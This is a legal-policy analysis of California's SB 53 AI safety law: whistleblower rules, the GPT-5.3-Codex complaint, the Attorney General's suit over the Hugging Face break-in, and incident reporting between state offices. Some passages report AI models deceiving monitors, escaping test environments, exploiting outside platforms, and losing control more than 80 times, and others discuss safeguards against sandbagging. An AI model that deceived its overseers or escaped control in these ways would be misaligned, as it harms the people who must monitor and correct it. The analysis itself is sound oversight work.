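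Even so, OpenAI seems to have told his office that the company had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint includes this disclosure, which is the source of Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents. They were not 80 separate cyberattacks, and without a death or injury, none was reportable as a loss of control.

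### Whom covered employees may tell

Employees may know about violations that nobody outside the company could find, such as a skipped safety test or an incident that managers decided not to report. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code protects covered employees who take this information to:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over them at the company;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

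Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The office must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during its initial review, according to the committee's summary of the hotline law. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing at least once a year.

Section 1107.1 does not list Cal OES among the recipients of protected disclosures. An engineer who knows that the company hid an incident might call Cal OES because it should have received the report, but the section would not protect that call.

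California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills part of this gap. It protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Hiding a critical safety incident violates SB 53, so section 1102.5 should protect the engineer for reporting it to Cal OES. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, such as a legislative committee. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from exercising these rights.

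But section 1102.5 does not help an employee who has found a danger without a violation of law. Suppose a safety researcher believes that a model could help someone release a biological weapon, even though the company has followed its framework and published everything it should. If the researcher is a covered employee with reasonable cause for this belief, section 1107.1 protects a disclosure to the Attorney General. It does not protect the same disclosure to Cal OES, and section 1102.5 probably doesn't either, because the company has not broken any law. A colleague who is not a covered employee would probably have no protection under either section, even for a disclosure to the Attorney General.

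A covered employee with a safety concern should generally go to the Attorney General, although Cal OES reviews incidents.

If a company retaliates, the employee can sue without waiting for the Attorney General. The employee must show that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins may recover attorney's fees. These rules apply to all frontier developers, so a smaller company that fires a whistleblower faces serious legal risk even though it would face no SB 53 penalty for the violation the employee disclosed.

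### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation of a violation came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

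OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies the risks of the company's models and sets out matching safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. The framework requires protections to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before releasing the model.

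OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing, and that its internal experts agreed. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

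The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

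The argument about autonomy is weaker than it looks because, in a penalty case, the Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI violated its framework. OpenAI had conceded that it lacked a definitive test and relied on proxies, so it is reasonable to doubt its conclusion. But showing that the company might have been wrong about the model would not prove a violation unless the framework required it to rule out autonomy with more certainty.

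The argument about the wording is more serious. If the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, having intended something different would not excuse OpenAI, because the good-faith defence covers only false statements. If the clarification in the safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI also needed to update the framework and publish a justification.

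Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies write their own plans and change them as needed. He is right that OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by rewriting one passage before the release. But if the framework was ambiguous, a judge might hesitate to impose a large penalty for a reasonable reading of it, so the case would not be an ideal first test.

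OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Bonta had not announced any action over the complaint by mid-November.

### The suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Bonta's unfair competition and public nuisance suit of 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC concerns much of the same conduct that SB 53 addresses. IBTimes UK reports that he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, not the maximum of $1 million under section 22757.15, which suggests that he is not using that section. The unfair competition claim could still include a breach of SB 53 among the unlawful practices, although the news accounts do not mention this.

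Some of the allegations closely resemble SB 53 violations. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior." Such deception can be a critical safety incident under SB 53. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, which resembles a violation of the law's ban on misleading statements.

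The older laws are probably easier to use here than SB 53. To penalize OpenAI for an unreported deception, Bonta would have to prove that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, even though a Cal OES official has said publicly that the break-in was below the reporting threshold. He could penalize a misleading statement only if he connected it to catastrophic risk, which has high thresholds for casualties and damage, or to OpenAI's compliance with its framework. The Unfair Competition Law does not impose these requirements, and a public nuisance claim can address a continuing danger before anyone is hurt.

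They also offer remedies that section 22757.15 lacks. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. For a company of OpenAI's size, either could matter much more than a few million dollars in penalties.

OpenAI told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. But Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026). He had not announced a suit against Anthropic by mid-November, and no court had ruled on his allegations against OpenAI.

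## How information passes between the two offices, and the case for separating them

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for failing to report an incident, but the reports go to Cal OES. SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES to share them with the Attorney General. The Legislature split the work this way late in the drafting and did not clearly explain why.

### How Cal OES replaced the Attorney General

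The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed on 16 July 2025 gave almost all of the administration to the Attorney General. The Attorney General would have received and reviewed developers' incident reports, published yearly totals, adjusted which developers the law covered, and sued for penalties. Amendments of 5 September sent the incident reports to Cal OES instead.

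None of the legislative analyses from that month gives a reason. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill, but the change of recipient is not among them. The Assembly floor analysis repeats the list. The Senate floor analysis describes reports going to Cal OES, but it reprints a statement from Senator Wiener's office in which they still go to the Attorney General.

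A desire for speed is a poor explanation for separating the two offices. In July, the committee asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. It responded by adding the 24-hour notice to law enforcement, which it thought could act in ways the Attorney General might not be able to. In September, it said that law enforcement could likewise act in ways Cal OES might not be able to.

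Cost is a slightly better reason for the separation. The Senate floor analysis includes an older estimate from the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads. The department expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that for eight staff and outside consultants, and said it could not absorb the cost. After the change, the Assembly floor analysis put Cal OES's costs at perhaps the low millions of dollars a year. The Department of Justice would still need at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hired enforcement staff. The change therefore reduced the department's expected costs but probably didn't save the state money.

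Cal OES also already housed the state's cybersecurity center, which may be the most natural reason for choosing it. That is a guess, because these analyses do not give that reason. They also do not include the candour argument people now make for separate offices.

### What section 22757.13(e) allows

Under section 22757.13(e), the Attorney General or Cal OES "may transmit" reports of critical safety incidents and reports from covered employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies."

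This list does not name the Attorney General, probably because of how the bill was drafted. In July, the committee proposed the power to share incident reports because the reports would have gone only to the Attorney General, and other decision-makers might have overlooked serious risks without them. The Attorney General therefore did not need to be a recipient. When the Legislature moved the reports to Cal OES, it added Cal OES as a sender but did not change the recipients.

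Even so, the Attorney General's office should count as an appropriate state agency. It is the only office that can seek SB 53's penalties, so it seems the most appropriate one to receive a report that suggests a violation. Section 11000 of the Government Code defines "state agency" to include every state office and officer, though that definition is not binding here because it applies to other laws.

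Before sending a report, either office must "strongly consider" risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. An office that has weighed these risks can still send the report. But all four are reasons for caution, and the Legislature did not list any reasons for sharing, such as a suspected violation. It also set no deadline and did not require a written decision. If a cautious official at Cal OES keeps a report, the Attorney General may never know that Cal OES had one it could have sent.

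The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot get one by asking for it. Under section 7921.505 of the Government Code, one state office can still share a report with another that agrees to keep it confidential, and the report stays exempt.

Internal-use summaries are harder to share. Section 22757.13(e) does not mention them, and Cal OES must limit access to people with a specific need to know. A lawyer investigating a misleading summary would seem to qualify, but the company could argue that the Legislature chose which documents the offices may pass on and left this one out. If a company never submits a summary, Cal OES could tell the Attorney General that the company had missed its own schedule without revealing anything confidential, because there would be no document to protect.

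The Attorney General may also send information to Cal OES, such as an engineer's report that a company hid an incident. The whistleblower hotline law, by contrast, requires the Attorney General to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. For a violation of SB 53, however, that authority is probably the Attorney General's own office, so this duty may not help Cal OES much.

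The engineer has some reason to worry about a transfer. Employee confidentiality is not among the four risks the offices must consider, although the Legislature did protect it in the yearly public report on employee disclosures. A detailed account from a team of five could identify its source even without a name.

SB 53 also does not expressly bar the Attorney General from using an incident report in a penalty suit. California courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, and a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination. If the Attorney General receives a report and later sues, the company should expect the report to be used as evidence.

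The two offices may also have informal contact. The Attorney General's office belongs to the cybersecurity center that runs the reporting portal, so its staff could hear about an incident through the center. Membership alone does not entitle them to read the reports.

### A report that arrives nine days late

Suppose a large frontier developer discovers on 1 March that it lost control of a model and that one person was injured as a result. The company has shut the model down, so there is no imminent danger and it does not have to give 24-hour notice. It must report to Cal OES by 16 March, but it files on 25 March.

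| Date | Who knows about the incident | Who can act | How the matter can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company, and perhaps the injured person | The company can report; the injured person can use the public form | The injured person may not realize that an AI model was involved |
| 16 March | The same people | The company can still report on time | Cal OES is not expecting a report, so it cannot notice that one is missing |
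| 17 to 24 March | The same people | A covered employee can tell the Attorney General about the violation | Employees may stay silent or assume that someone has filed |
| 25 March | Cal OES as well | Cal OES must review the report and may pass it on | Cal OES may not notice that it is late, or may keep it |
| Afterwards | The Attorney General, if someone passes on the information | The Attorney General can investigate and sue | The Attorney General may decide that the case is too small |

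The weakest point is 25 March, when Cal OES receives the report but may be unable to tell that it is late. SB 53 gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The report must include the date of the incident but need not include the date of discovery. If the loss of control happened on 20 February, the report would arrive 33 days later. It would be late if the company discovered the incident on 1 March, but on time if it discovered it on 12 March. Cal OES can ask for the discovery date but cannot require the company to provide it.

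Suppose the company volunteers the date, and Cal OES sees that the report is nine days late. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to tell the Attorney General. Its staff might reasonably feel that having the report matters most, and that referring a company for a penalty would discourage others from filing. Or they might routinely refer every late report. Either policy would be lawful, so Cal OES can decide whether the Attorney General hears about a violation, even though only the Attorney General can seek penalties.

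If the Attorney General does get the report, it may still be hard to prove that the company filed late. The company might say that on 1 March it only suspected its model had caused the injury, and that it confirmed this on 10 March. The deadline would then have been 25 March, and there would be no violation. The Attorney General could subpoena the company's internal messages to find out what it knew, but this is a lot of work for a nine-day delay and one injury. Many prosecutors would drop the matter, and that might be the right decision.

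In July, the committee proposed a more lenient way to handle cases like this. It would have divided violations into tiers, with the lowest covering unknowing violations that created no serious danger, such as publishing a required report late. A developer in that tier would have had 30 days to correct the problem after hearing from the Attorney General. Business groups later asked for 60 days and complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. The enacted law has no correction period, so a company can face a penalty for filing late even after it has filed.

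This creates an awkward choice for a company that realizes on 17 March that it has missed the deadline. Filing late gives the state evidence of a violation. Staying silent is a worse violation, and a judge could penalize it more heavily, but only if somebody finds out. Silence is riskier when there is a reliable whistleblower, but without one, SB 53 gives the company too little reason to come forward.

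A report that never comes is harder to detect than a late one, because Cal OES has no list of incidents to compare with the reports it receives. A false report may be easier to suspect, for example if the company describes a minor fault and a hospital describes something else. But the Attorney General, who can demand documents, may not know there is anything to investigate.

Two small changes would fix much of this. Developers could state the date of discovery on the form, and Cal OES could send the Attorney General a list of late filings. The list would need only each company's name and the dates, so it would not expose trade secrets or details of a security weakness.

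### Whether companies are more candid with Cal OES

The best argument for separate offices is that a company will tell more to a body that cannot punish it. An incident report requires only a short description, so a company can easily be vague. If the report went straight to the Attorney General, the company's lawyers would probably disclose as little as the law allows.

The objection is that SB 53 separates the offices but lets them share information. Cal OES can send the whole report to the Attorney General the day it arrives, and the Attorney General can then use it in court. A careful lawyer will therefore write every report as if the Attorney General would read it.

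Aviation is a useful test because the United States tried both arrangements. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mountain about six weeks earlier, but their warning had not gone beyond their own company. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can suspend their licences, set up a program to collect reports of such hazards. The FAA soon concluded that the program would work better if somebody else received the reports. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over that job in 1976 and still runs the program, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

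This is good evidence that the recipient matters, but the FAA combined a different recipient with other protections. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. And under FAA policy, a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they have had no other violation in the past five years and can show that they reported the incident within ten days.

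SB 53 copies the separate recipient used in aviation reporting but none of the protections that make it safe for a pilot to be honest. Cal OES does not have to remove the company's name before passing on a report, the Attorney General may use the report in a suit, and a company that reports promptly gets no reduction in the penalty unless a judge allows one.

The comparison has limits. Pilots report to NASA voluntarily, while SB 53 requires companies to report, so California does not need to persuade them in the same way. Most incidents that SB 53 covers also involve death or injury, which makes them resemble accidents, and the aviation protections do not cover accidents. The closest match to a near miss is a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone. The state depends most on the company's honesty for this kind of incident, because the company may be the only one that knows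 it happened.

A law can require companies to report incidents and also limit how governments use those reports against them. Congress did both in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Once its reporting rules apply, companies that run critical infrastructure must report major cyberattacks to a federal agency. Governments generally may not take enforcement action against a company using information obtained solely from its report. They can still act on evidence from elsewhere, so reporting an incident does not give the company immunity. California could adopt a similar rule, but it would need an exception for late-reporting penalties, because the date of the report is the main evidence that it was late.

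The California Report supports part of the argument about candour. In a passage that the committee quoted, the experts noted that reporting systems in other fields collect "near misses, and other unforeseen hazards" as well as harm. They expected such systems to narrow the gap between what companies know and what governments know, and to help regulators and industry work together on solutions. Such a system needs frank and detailed reports. But the same reasoning also supports letting more of the government see them, and the passage does not recommend withholding reports from an office that can impose consequences.

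The California Legislature justified keeping the reports confidential by finding that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident" if the public saw it. This explanation has nothing to do with candour. It is a sound reason to keep a report away from hackers, but not from the Attorney General.

Separate offices might still help a little. Engineers may speak more freely to a cybersecurity analyst than to a lawyer, and Cal OES could build trust by referring only serious violations. But that trust would depend on the habits of the people working there, and companies know that a new director could change the policy without a change in the law.

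### Whether an emergency agency acts faster

Cal OES is better prepared for emergencies than a law office. Its State Warning Center operates 24 hours a day, identifies emerging threats and alerts every level of government, according to a California Senate (2023) background paper on wildfires. If a model were helping someone attack a water system, the center could warn the operators before the Attorney General's office had assigned a lawyer.

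But SB 53 makes little use of this speed. An ordinary report can arrive 15 days after the company discovers the incident, when a warning may be useless. The urgent notice does not have to go to Cal OES, so a company could call the FBI and send Cal OES nothing for two weeks.

A fast response also does not require the offices to be separate. The portal could send each report to both offices at once, and Cal OES could start work while the Attorney General waited. The advantage of Cal OES is its technical staff, which would justify sending the reports there even if it had to share all of them with the Attorney General.

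### Whether the offices check each other

Two offices with different leaders should be harder to capture than one. The Governor, whose administration includes Cal OES, may want good relations with AI companies, which are important to California's economy. The Attorney General can sue a company that the Governor would prefer to leave alone. If the Attorney General ignored a serious violation, Cal OES could send the incident report to the Legislature.

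The separation works only if each office knows what the other is doing. The Attorney General cannot object to a Cal OES decision that nobody has disclosed, and Cal OES may pass on a report without learning what happened to it. Each office may also wrongly assume that the other is handling a problem. In the example of the late report, Cal OES might leave the missed deadline to the Attorney General, who does not know about it.

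The Legislature is in the best position to supervise both offices, because either one may send it reports. It can also hold hearings and ask how many reports came in late and how many went to the Attorney General. But neither office has to send it reports, and a committee cannot ask about a particular report if it does not know the report exists.

Dividing the work also has a drawback, because both offices need people who understand frontier models, one to review incidents and the other to prove violations in court. These people are expensive, and AI companies want to hire them too. A single office could use the same experts for both jobs, but it would lose whatever candour the separation provides.

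On balance, separate offices seem defensible, but the present rules provide few of the benefits of separation. SB 53 currently lacks two provisions that would help. A limit on the use of reports in court would give companies a reason to be candid, and a duty to tell the Attorney General about late and missing documents would make the division a real check.

### New York's arrangement

New York also divides the work in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Large frontier developers will report incidents to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General can sue those that fail to report or that make false statements.

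The biggest difference is the deadline. New York allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days after discovery. If the developer in the example made that determination on 1 March, its New York report would be due on 4 March, and a report filed on 25 March would be three weeks late. The shorter period gives the state a better chance to respond while the report is still useful, but the first report will contain more guesses.

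New York's choice of recipient also weakens the argument about candour. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and has fined many of them, so a company may find it less reassuring than an emergency agency, even though the Attorney General brings the lawsuits over unreported incidents. But because the department supervises companies every day, it has much more experience than Cal OES in following up on late paperwork.

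## The two annual anonymized reports

SB 53 requires Cal OES to report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must report each year on disclosures from covered employees, the safety staff whom the law protects when they warn of certain dangers or violations. The public has no right to see the underlying documents, so these reports may be the only regular official accounts of their contents.

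Both duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the deadline for the first reports is unclear. The two offices must report "beginning" on that date, which could mean that the first reports are due then or only that the duty starts then. The Department of Technology, by contrast, must deliver its recommendations on definitions "on or before" that date. Each report covers the period since the previous one, so the first should go back to 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

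Neither report is due yet, and neither seems to have come out early. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page did not list one as of 23 August 2026, and Attorney General Bonta does not appear to have announced his. Cal OES has some experience reporting to the Legislature. Its page lists several earlier reports on the activities and spending of the cybersecurity center that runs the SB 53 portal.

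### What "anonymized" and "aggregated" mean

Both reports must contain "anonymized and aggregated information", but the Legislature defined neither word. Anonymizing information means removing whatever identifies the people or companies involved, and aggregating it means combining separate cases into totals, averages or other group figures. The California Health and Human Services Agency's *Data De-Identification Guidelines (DDG)* (2025), a template for its departments, contrasts aggregate data with record-level data, which is specific to one person or entity.

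A statement can be aggregated without being anonymized, such as "OpenAI had three incidents," or anonymized without being aggregated, such as "In May, a model hid its activity from the engineers monitoring it." The statement "Developers reported three incidents, two of them from internal use" meets both requirements.

The aggregation requirement makes the reports less informative, because the lessons of an incident are usually in the details. An anonymized account of how a model got past its monitoring could help other developers fix the same weakness, but a strict reading of the requirement would bar Cal OES from including it. A court might allow a few such accounts alongside the totals, but a cautious agency would probably not risk including them.

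### What the reports must leave out

Neither office may include information that would compromise any of the following:

- a frontier developer's trade secrets;
- a frontier developer's cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

Both reports must also leave out anything that federal or state law prohibits. The Attorney General must also protect the confidentiality of covered employees.

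These limits are stricter than the rule for passing individual reports to other parts of government, which only requires the offices to "strongly consider" similar risks. The listed risks do not include embarrassment, so the offices may not withhold the totals just because they make the industry look careless.

Each office decides what would be too harmful to include, and SB 53 does not require it to disclose that it has left something out. A legislator who receives a very short report may therefore be unable to tell whether the office had little to report or left information out.

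### Whether the public can read them

Both offices send their reports to the Legislature and the Governor. SB 53 requires them to submit the reports to the Legislature under section 9795 of the Government Code. According to the text in Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*, a state agency must post any report covered by that section on its website. The annual reports should therefore be public, although SB 53 does not expressly require either office to publish its report.

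This rule very likely applies to the Attorney General as well as to agencies like Cal OES, because the broad definition of "state agency" in section 11000 applies to the title of the Government Code that contains section 9795.

Section 9795 requires each office to send electronic copies of its report to officials of both houses, along with a summary of no more than one page. Every member gets the summary, but members get the full report only if they ask for it. Most will probably read only the summary, which has little room to explain what a total includes and excludes.

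### Why the underlying reports stay confidential

The California Public Records Act normally lets anyone request state records. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to Cal OES, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports. The California Constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access, so SB 53 includes a finding about threats to public safety and to incident response.

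Those threats are a good reason to withhold dangerous details, but a weaker reason to withhold whole documents. An agency normally has to release the parts of a record that are not exempt. SB 53 exempts the entire incident report, including harmless facts such as its date, and the exemption never expires, even after the developer has fixed the weakness that the report describes.

The exemption lets Cal OES refuse a request for an incident report, but it does not stop the developer from publishing its own copy. It also does not expressly cover a log of how many reports Cal OES has received. A journalist could request that log, if one exists, without waiting for the annual report, though Cal OES might refuse on other grounds.

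### Why the two totals will not match

Cal OES reports on incidents, while the Attorney General reports on employees' disclosures. Several employees may report the same incident, or none may. An employee may also disclose a violation unrelated to any incident.

The two offices also work from different definitions. In the statutory text that AGORA reproduces, the employee provisions are broader because they cover all foundation models and treat a theft of weights as an incident even if it damages only property.

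The broader definition of an incident affects the Attorney General's total only indirectly, by widening the group of covered employees. For example, an engineer whose job is to prevent thefts of model weights that could cause financial losses can be a covered employee, but the engineer's disclosure must still concern a danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53.

The table shows some ways the totals could differ, assuming both offices review everything they receive.

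| What happens | Added to Cal OES's total | Added to the Attorney General's total |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reports that it lost control of a frontier model, which injured someone; no employee contacts the Attorney General | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but three covered employees also contact the Attorney General about a related violation | 1 | 3 |
| A covered employee discloses that a large developer skipped a test its framework required | 0 | 1 |
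| A covered employee discloses a catastrophic danger from a model below the computing threshold | 0 | 1 |
| An employee who is not covered tells the Attorney General about an incident the developer hid | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters because the covered group is small. Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* how late amendments narrowed eligibility. The Attorney General could receive an important warning from someone outside the group and have no duty to count it.

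Cal OES will also have to decide whether to count voluntary reports about models below the computing threshold, because the definition of a critical safety incident that applies to Cal OES mentions only frontier models. If it counts these reports, it should list them separately.

### "Reviewed" does not mean "received"

Under the statute, the annual report covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed", though the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* described it as covering incidents that the agency "receives". Cal OES may ignore reports from the public, so an incident could be missing from the total even if ten people reported it.

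If a developer files a report in December and Cal OES reviews it in February, the incident may not be counted until the following year. The review has no deadline, so a backlog could make a bad year look better than it was. The Attorney General's total has a similar weakness because it includes only employee reports that the office has reviewed, and SB 53 does not expressly require the office to review them.

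A review may also be shallow. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Cal OES could therefore include an incident in the total after someone there reads a few sentences from the company and finds them plausible.

### Two incidents among six companies

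Anonymizing the totals is difficult because so few companies train frontier models. Suppose there are six, all large, and Cal OES reviews two incidents in a year. One was a loss of control at company A that injured a technician and made the news. The other, known only to company D and Cal OES, happened when a model that company D used internally deceived the engineers monitoring it.

If Cal OES reports only that there were two incidents, a reader who knows about the one at company A can infer that there was one more. It could have happened at any of the six companies, including A. Each added detail about the second incident gives the reader something to compare with public information.

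| Detail Cal OES adds | What the reader already knows | Companies still likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | Company A had one incident | 6 |
| The month was October | Three companies suddenly delayed or withdrew a model around then | 3 |
| The model deceived its developer | Two of those three had seen similar deception in published tests | 2 |
| The incident involved internal use | Only one of those two was using an unreleased model widely inside the company | 1 |

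All these details come from items on the incident form, so Cal OES will have them ready to publish. The reader's conclusion is still a guess, because company D might not have delayed anything and another company might have had an ordinary software problem in October. But a wrong guess is also harmful. Journalists could ask all six companies whether they were responsible, and if five truthfully said no, the sixth would struggle to stay anonymous.

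A rival can identify the developer behind the second incident even more easily than a journalist can, because it knows whether the incident was its own and can rule itself out if it wasn't.

### Whether to hide small numbers

Health departments face a similar problem when they publish figures on rare diseases. Under the CalHHS guidelines, a department should look more closely at a figure that comes from fewer than 11 people or describes a population of fewer than 20,000, but it does not automatically have to hide the figure. According to the guidelines, departments typically show zeros because nobody can identify an event that did not happen.

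The guidelines then offer a scoring system. A department can normally publish a table that scores 12 or less. If the score is higher, the department should hide or combine some figures, or document why the risk is low. A count of fewer than 11 events adds 7 points. A yearly total adds nothing, while a monthly one adds 5. A statewide figure subtracts 5 because California's population is large.

Under those rules, a statewide total of two incidents in a year scores 2, far below the limit. But California's population is the wrong comparison, because every incident must come from one of six companies. Using the smallest population's score of 7 points instead of the statewide score raises the total score to 14, and reporting the month raises it to 19. This adaptation is rough, but it suggests that even a yearly total alone deserves some thought.

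Cal OES does not have to follow these guidelines, which CalHHS wrote for its own departments to protect individuals. Their first step exempts tables with no personal characteristics from the small-number test. The guidelines fit the Attorney General's report better because it concerns individual employees. If only one covered employee made a disclosure, the company's managers might already suspect who it was, and a note that the disclosure concerned biological weapons could confirm their suspicion.

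A strict rule against publishing any number from 1 to 10 would leave the reports almost empty. In the example, Cal OES could state only that between one and ten incidents occurred. Hiding numbers in a more detailed table might not work either. If Cal OES showed zeros for two types of incident and hid the figures for loss of control and deception, a reader who knew about company A's incident would still learn that another incident involved deception.

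Cal OES would do better to publish each year's total without a breakdown and report the types of incident for several years combined. The CalHHS scoring also treats longer periods as safer. But Cal OES should not update the combined table every year, because readers could subtract the old figures from the new ones and recover the latest year's figures.

### What a legislator could learn

The Legislature wanted SB 53 to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), similarly describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policies. It says California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information.

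A yearly total is weak evidence for most policies. A rise from two incidents to four could mean that models became more dangerous, companies reported more honestly, or Cal OES cleared a backlog. A legislator also could not tell from the total whether all four happened at one careless company or at four different ones.

A legislative committee could still use the total to raise questions. If Cal OES reported no incidents while the Attorney General reported five employee disclosures, the committee could ask whether any of those employees described an incident that their company never reported. There might be no such incident, since all five might have warned of dangers that had not yet caused harm. Either office may also give the Legislature the underlying reports, so a committee that sees something odd in the totals can ask for them.

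### What a report of zero incidents would mean

Cal OES may well report zero incidents for 2026. The Hugging Face break-in was probably the year's best-known AI incident, and a Cal OES official has said it was below the reporting threshold.

A count of zero incidents would seem inconsistent with other official statements. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, published by the Governor of California on 18 November 2026, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In his suit against OpenAI, Bonta alleges that the company publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators there had been more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this allegation, and most of the incidents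 may have been minor.

A report of zero incidents would be poor evidence that frontier models were safe, because the most likely explanation is that the statutory threshold is high. A developer might also have missed or hidden an incident, or Cal OES might not have finished its reviews.

Experience in Europe suggests that companies may also leave incidents unreported because they are unsure what the law requires. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a code repository, and suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. SB 53 also has unclear terms, including "loss of control", so the same problem could arise in California.

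A count of zero in the Attorney General's report would be just as ambiguous. Covered employees may have had nothing to disclose, may have raised their concerns inside the company or with a federal authority, or may have been afraid to speak.

### What the offices could add without naming companies

The safest additions would be figures on the state's own work. Cal OES could publish how many reports it received, how many it reviewed, and how many it judged to be below the threshold. It could also separate developers' reports from the public's and give the average review time. These figures would reveal little about any particular company, and they would make a zero much easier to interpret, because legislators could tell whether Cal OES had received no reports or had received twelve and found none above the threshold.

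Once Cal OES has enough incidents to combine, it could also describe common causes and remedies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a useful model. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must report the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, along with the harm. California's form does not ask for a root cause or corrective actions, so Cal OES would have to rely on what developers volunteered.

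Broader reporting would also help with anonymity. The Governor's November recommendations would expand incident reporting. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants a related change, which would have developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. If such events became reportable, Cal OES might have dozens of incidents to combine instead of two.

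But a large number of incidents does not keep a company anonymous if it reported most of them. If 70 of 80 incidents came from one developer, a table of their causes would mainly describe that developer's failures, and readers might guess which one it was. Statistical agencies have the same problem with business surveys, and often withhold a figure when too few firms contributed to it or one firm dominates it. Cal OES could adopt a similar rule, for example by describing a cause only when at least three companies had reported it, though with six companies in the field, that would leave out many causes.

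## How SB 53 gives way to federal rules

The state's annual figures depend on the incident reports developers send to Cal OES, and federal rules could stop those reports in two ways. Cal OES can accept a federal reporting rule in place of SB 53's own, which is called designation and affects only incident reporting. Congress could also override any part of SB 53 without California's consent, which is called preemption.

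### How designation works

Section 22757.13(h) to (j), which AGORA reproduces, sets out the procedure:

1. Cal OES finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" SB 53's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating the document.
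3. A frontier developer that wants to follow the federal rule declares this to Cal OES.
4. SB 53 then treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it follows the federal rule.
5. This continues until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation.

Cal OES "may" designate a document, so it can refuse even if the document meets both conditions. Once it does designate one, a developer needs no further approval to switch to that document.

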